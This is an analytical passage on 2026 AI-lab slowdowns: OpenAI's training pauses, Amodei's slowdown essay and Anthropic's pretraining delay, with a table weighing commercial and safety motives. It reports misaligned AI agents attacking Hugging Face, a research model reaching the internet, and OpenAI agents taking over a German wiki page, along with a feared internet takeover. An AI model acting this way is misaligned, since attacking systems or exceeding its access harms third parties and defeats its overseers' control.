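After the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. According to Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026), it also immediately suspended work on its research computers that might involve frontier models running code. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began, so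 outsiders can't work out how much time it lost.

A second pause followed in September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). This one covered OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

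The two-week and 11-day pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI was earning more than $20 billion a year in late 2025, or about $1.4 billion every 25 days, but it probably lost far less than this because customers kept paying for its existing products. The new monitoring may be the more lasting cost. OpenAI estimates that it takes 20% more computing power, which would add $200 million to a training run with $1 billion of compute.

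Commercial motives explain the summer pause well. OpenAI had harmed another company, could expect lawsuits and new regulation, and didn't have reliable control over its own research systems. Almost any business would have stopped to fix them. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. The September pause is slightly better evidence of caution because the incident that led to it seems to have been much less serious.

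### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the labs must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

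Amodei also explained that he hadn't supported a general slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought an extra year or two would now be far more useful. That is a reasonable case for changing his mind, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment only seven months earlier.

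He proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step by itself, which was to work with embedded evaluators, and it has since begun doing so. Mowshowitz found the same position in its prospectus, where every later step depends on the rest of the industry. He also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. That would make a slowdown in this research especially damaging for Anthropic.

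Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A shared slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead, and Amodei wrote that labs could do the extra safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But Karpf notes that Altman and Musk, who run two of Anthropic's rivals, responded favourably. They would have had little reason to do so if the plan helped only Anthropic.

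On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more broadly that Anthropic would take as long as safety required. He added that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure" (NPR). The promise covers training as well as release, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it has no threshold, and Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. NPR also reports that all seven co-founders, with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust that elects most of the board. The people making the promise could therefore help dissolve the body best placed to enforce it.

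Eleven days later, Amodei announced the six-week delay. The passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about pretraining, though some news reports described the delay as a pause in releases. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's pauses.

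Nolan reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one. That is much shorter than the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it, but only if the other labs kept going. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had also lost several weeks that autumn.

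The delay also looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent pace. METR estimated, according to ABC News, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If it kept up that pace for a year but lost six weeks completely, it would still make about as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, adding about $3.5 billion to the value of each co-founder's stake. The delay may not have caused the rise, since rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But its leaders didn't lose money that day. Better security for the model's weights also protects one of the company's most valuable assets.

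Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, though a false claim would be risky in a company with thousands of employees and embedded evaluators. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic has gone further alone than its prospectus suggested it would. Still, six weeks is a short delay for a company with so much cash, and a much longer one would test the promise better.

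### Altman's calls for caution

In November 2026 Sam Altman also said that the industry should be more careful. He described the rivalry between labs as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called this a bad thing.

OpenAI has sometimes acted accordingly, pausing training twice and cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. But it also released the first Astra before updating its safety framework, and dismissed three safety researchers in circumstances that are still disputed. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September of another incident, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed, in which a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page.

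OpenAI's research goals are also hard to reconcile with a slower pace. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to build defences. Kahn finds this circular, because it offers more powerful AI as protection against the dangers of powerful AI.

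Anthropic has been open to similar criticism. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that within about two weeks that spring and summer, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed to go public.

This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone who sincerely wants shared limits might keep working until they are in place. But an executive gives up very little by asking for such limits, just as Amodei gave up very little by signing the open letter in July. Altman's and Amodei's calls for caution are therefore much weaker evidence than the cancelled launch or the delayed training run.

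### How well each explanation fits

In the table, "growth" means pressure from a lab's own revenue, bills and investors. An explanation fits if it would have led us to expect what the company did, and partly fits if other motives seem to have mattered as much. A dash means the case doesn't test the explanation.

| Case | Growth | Competition | No binding law | Political pressure | Lessons learned |
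|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind softens its pause wording, 2025 | Partly | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Partly |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework, 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Partly |
| Meta reportedly weakens its pause pledge by mid-2026 | Partly | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Fits | Fits | Fits | Partly | Partly |
| Safe Superintelligence puts off products | Unclear | Doesn't fit | — | — | — |
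| DeepSeek publishes no framework | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | — |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | — | Doesn't fit | — |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Partly | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | — | — |
| OpenAI pauses training | Partly | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Fits |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Unclear | Partly |
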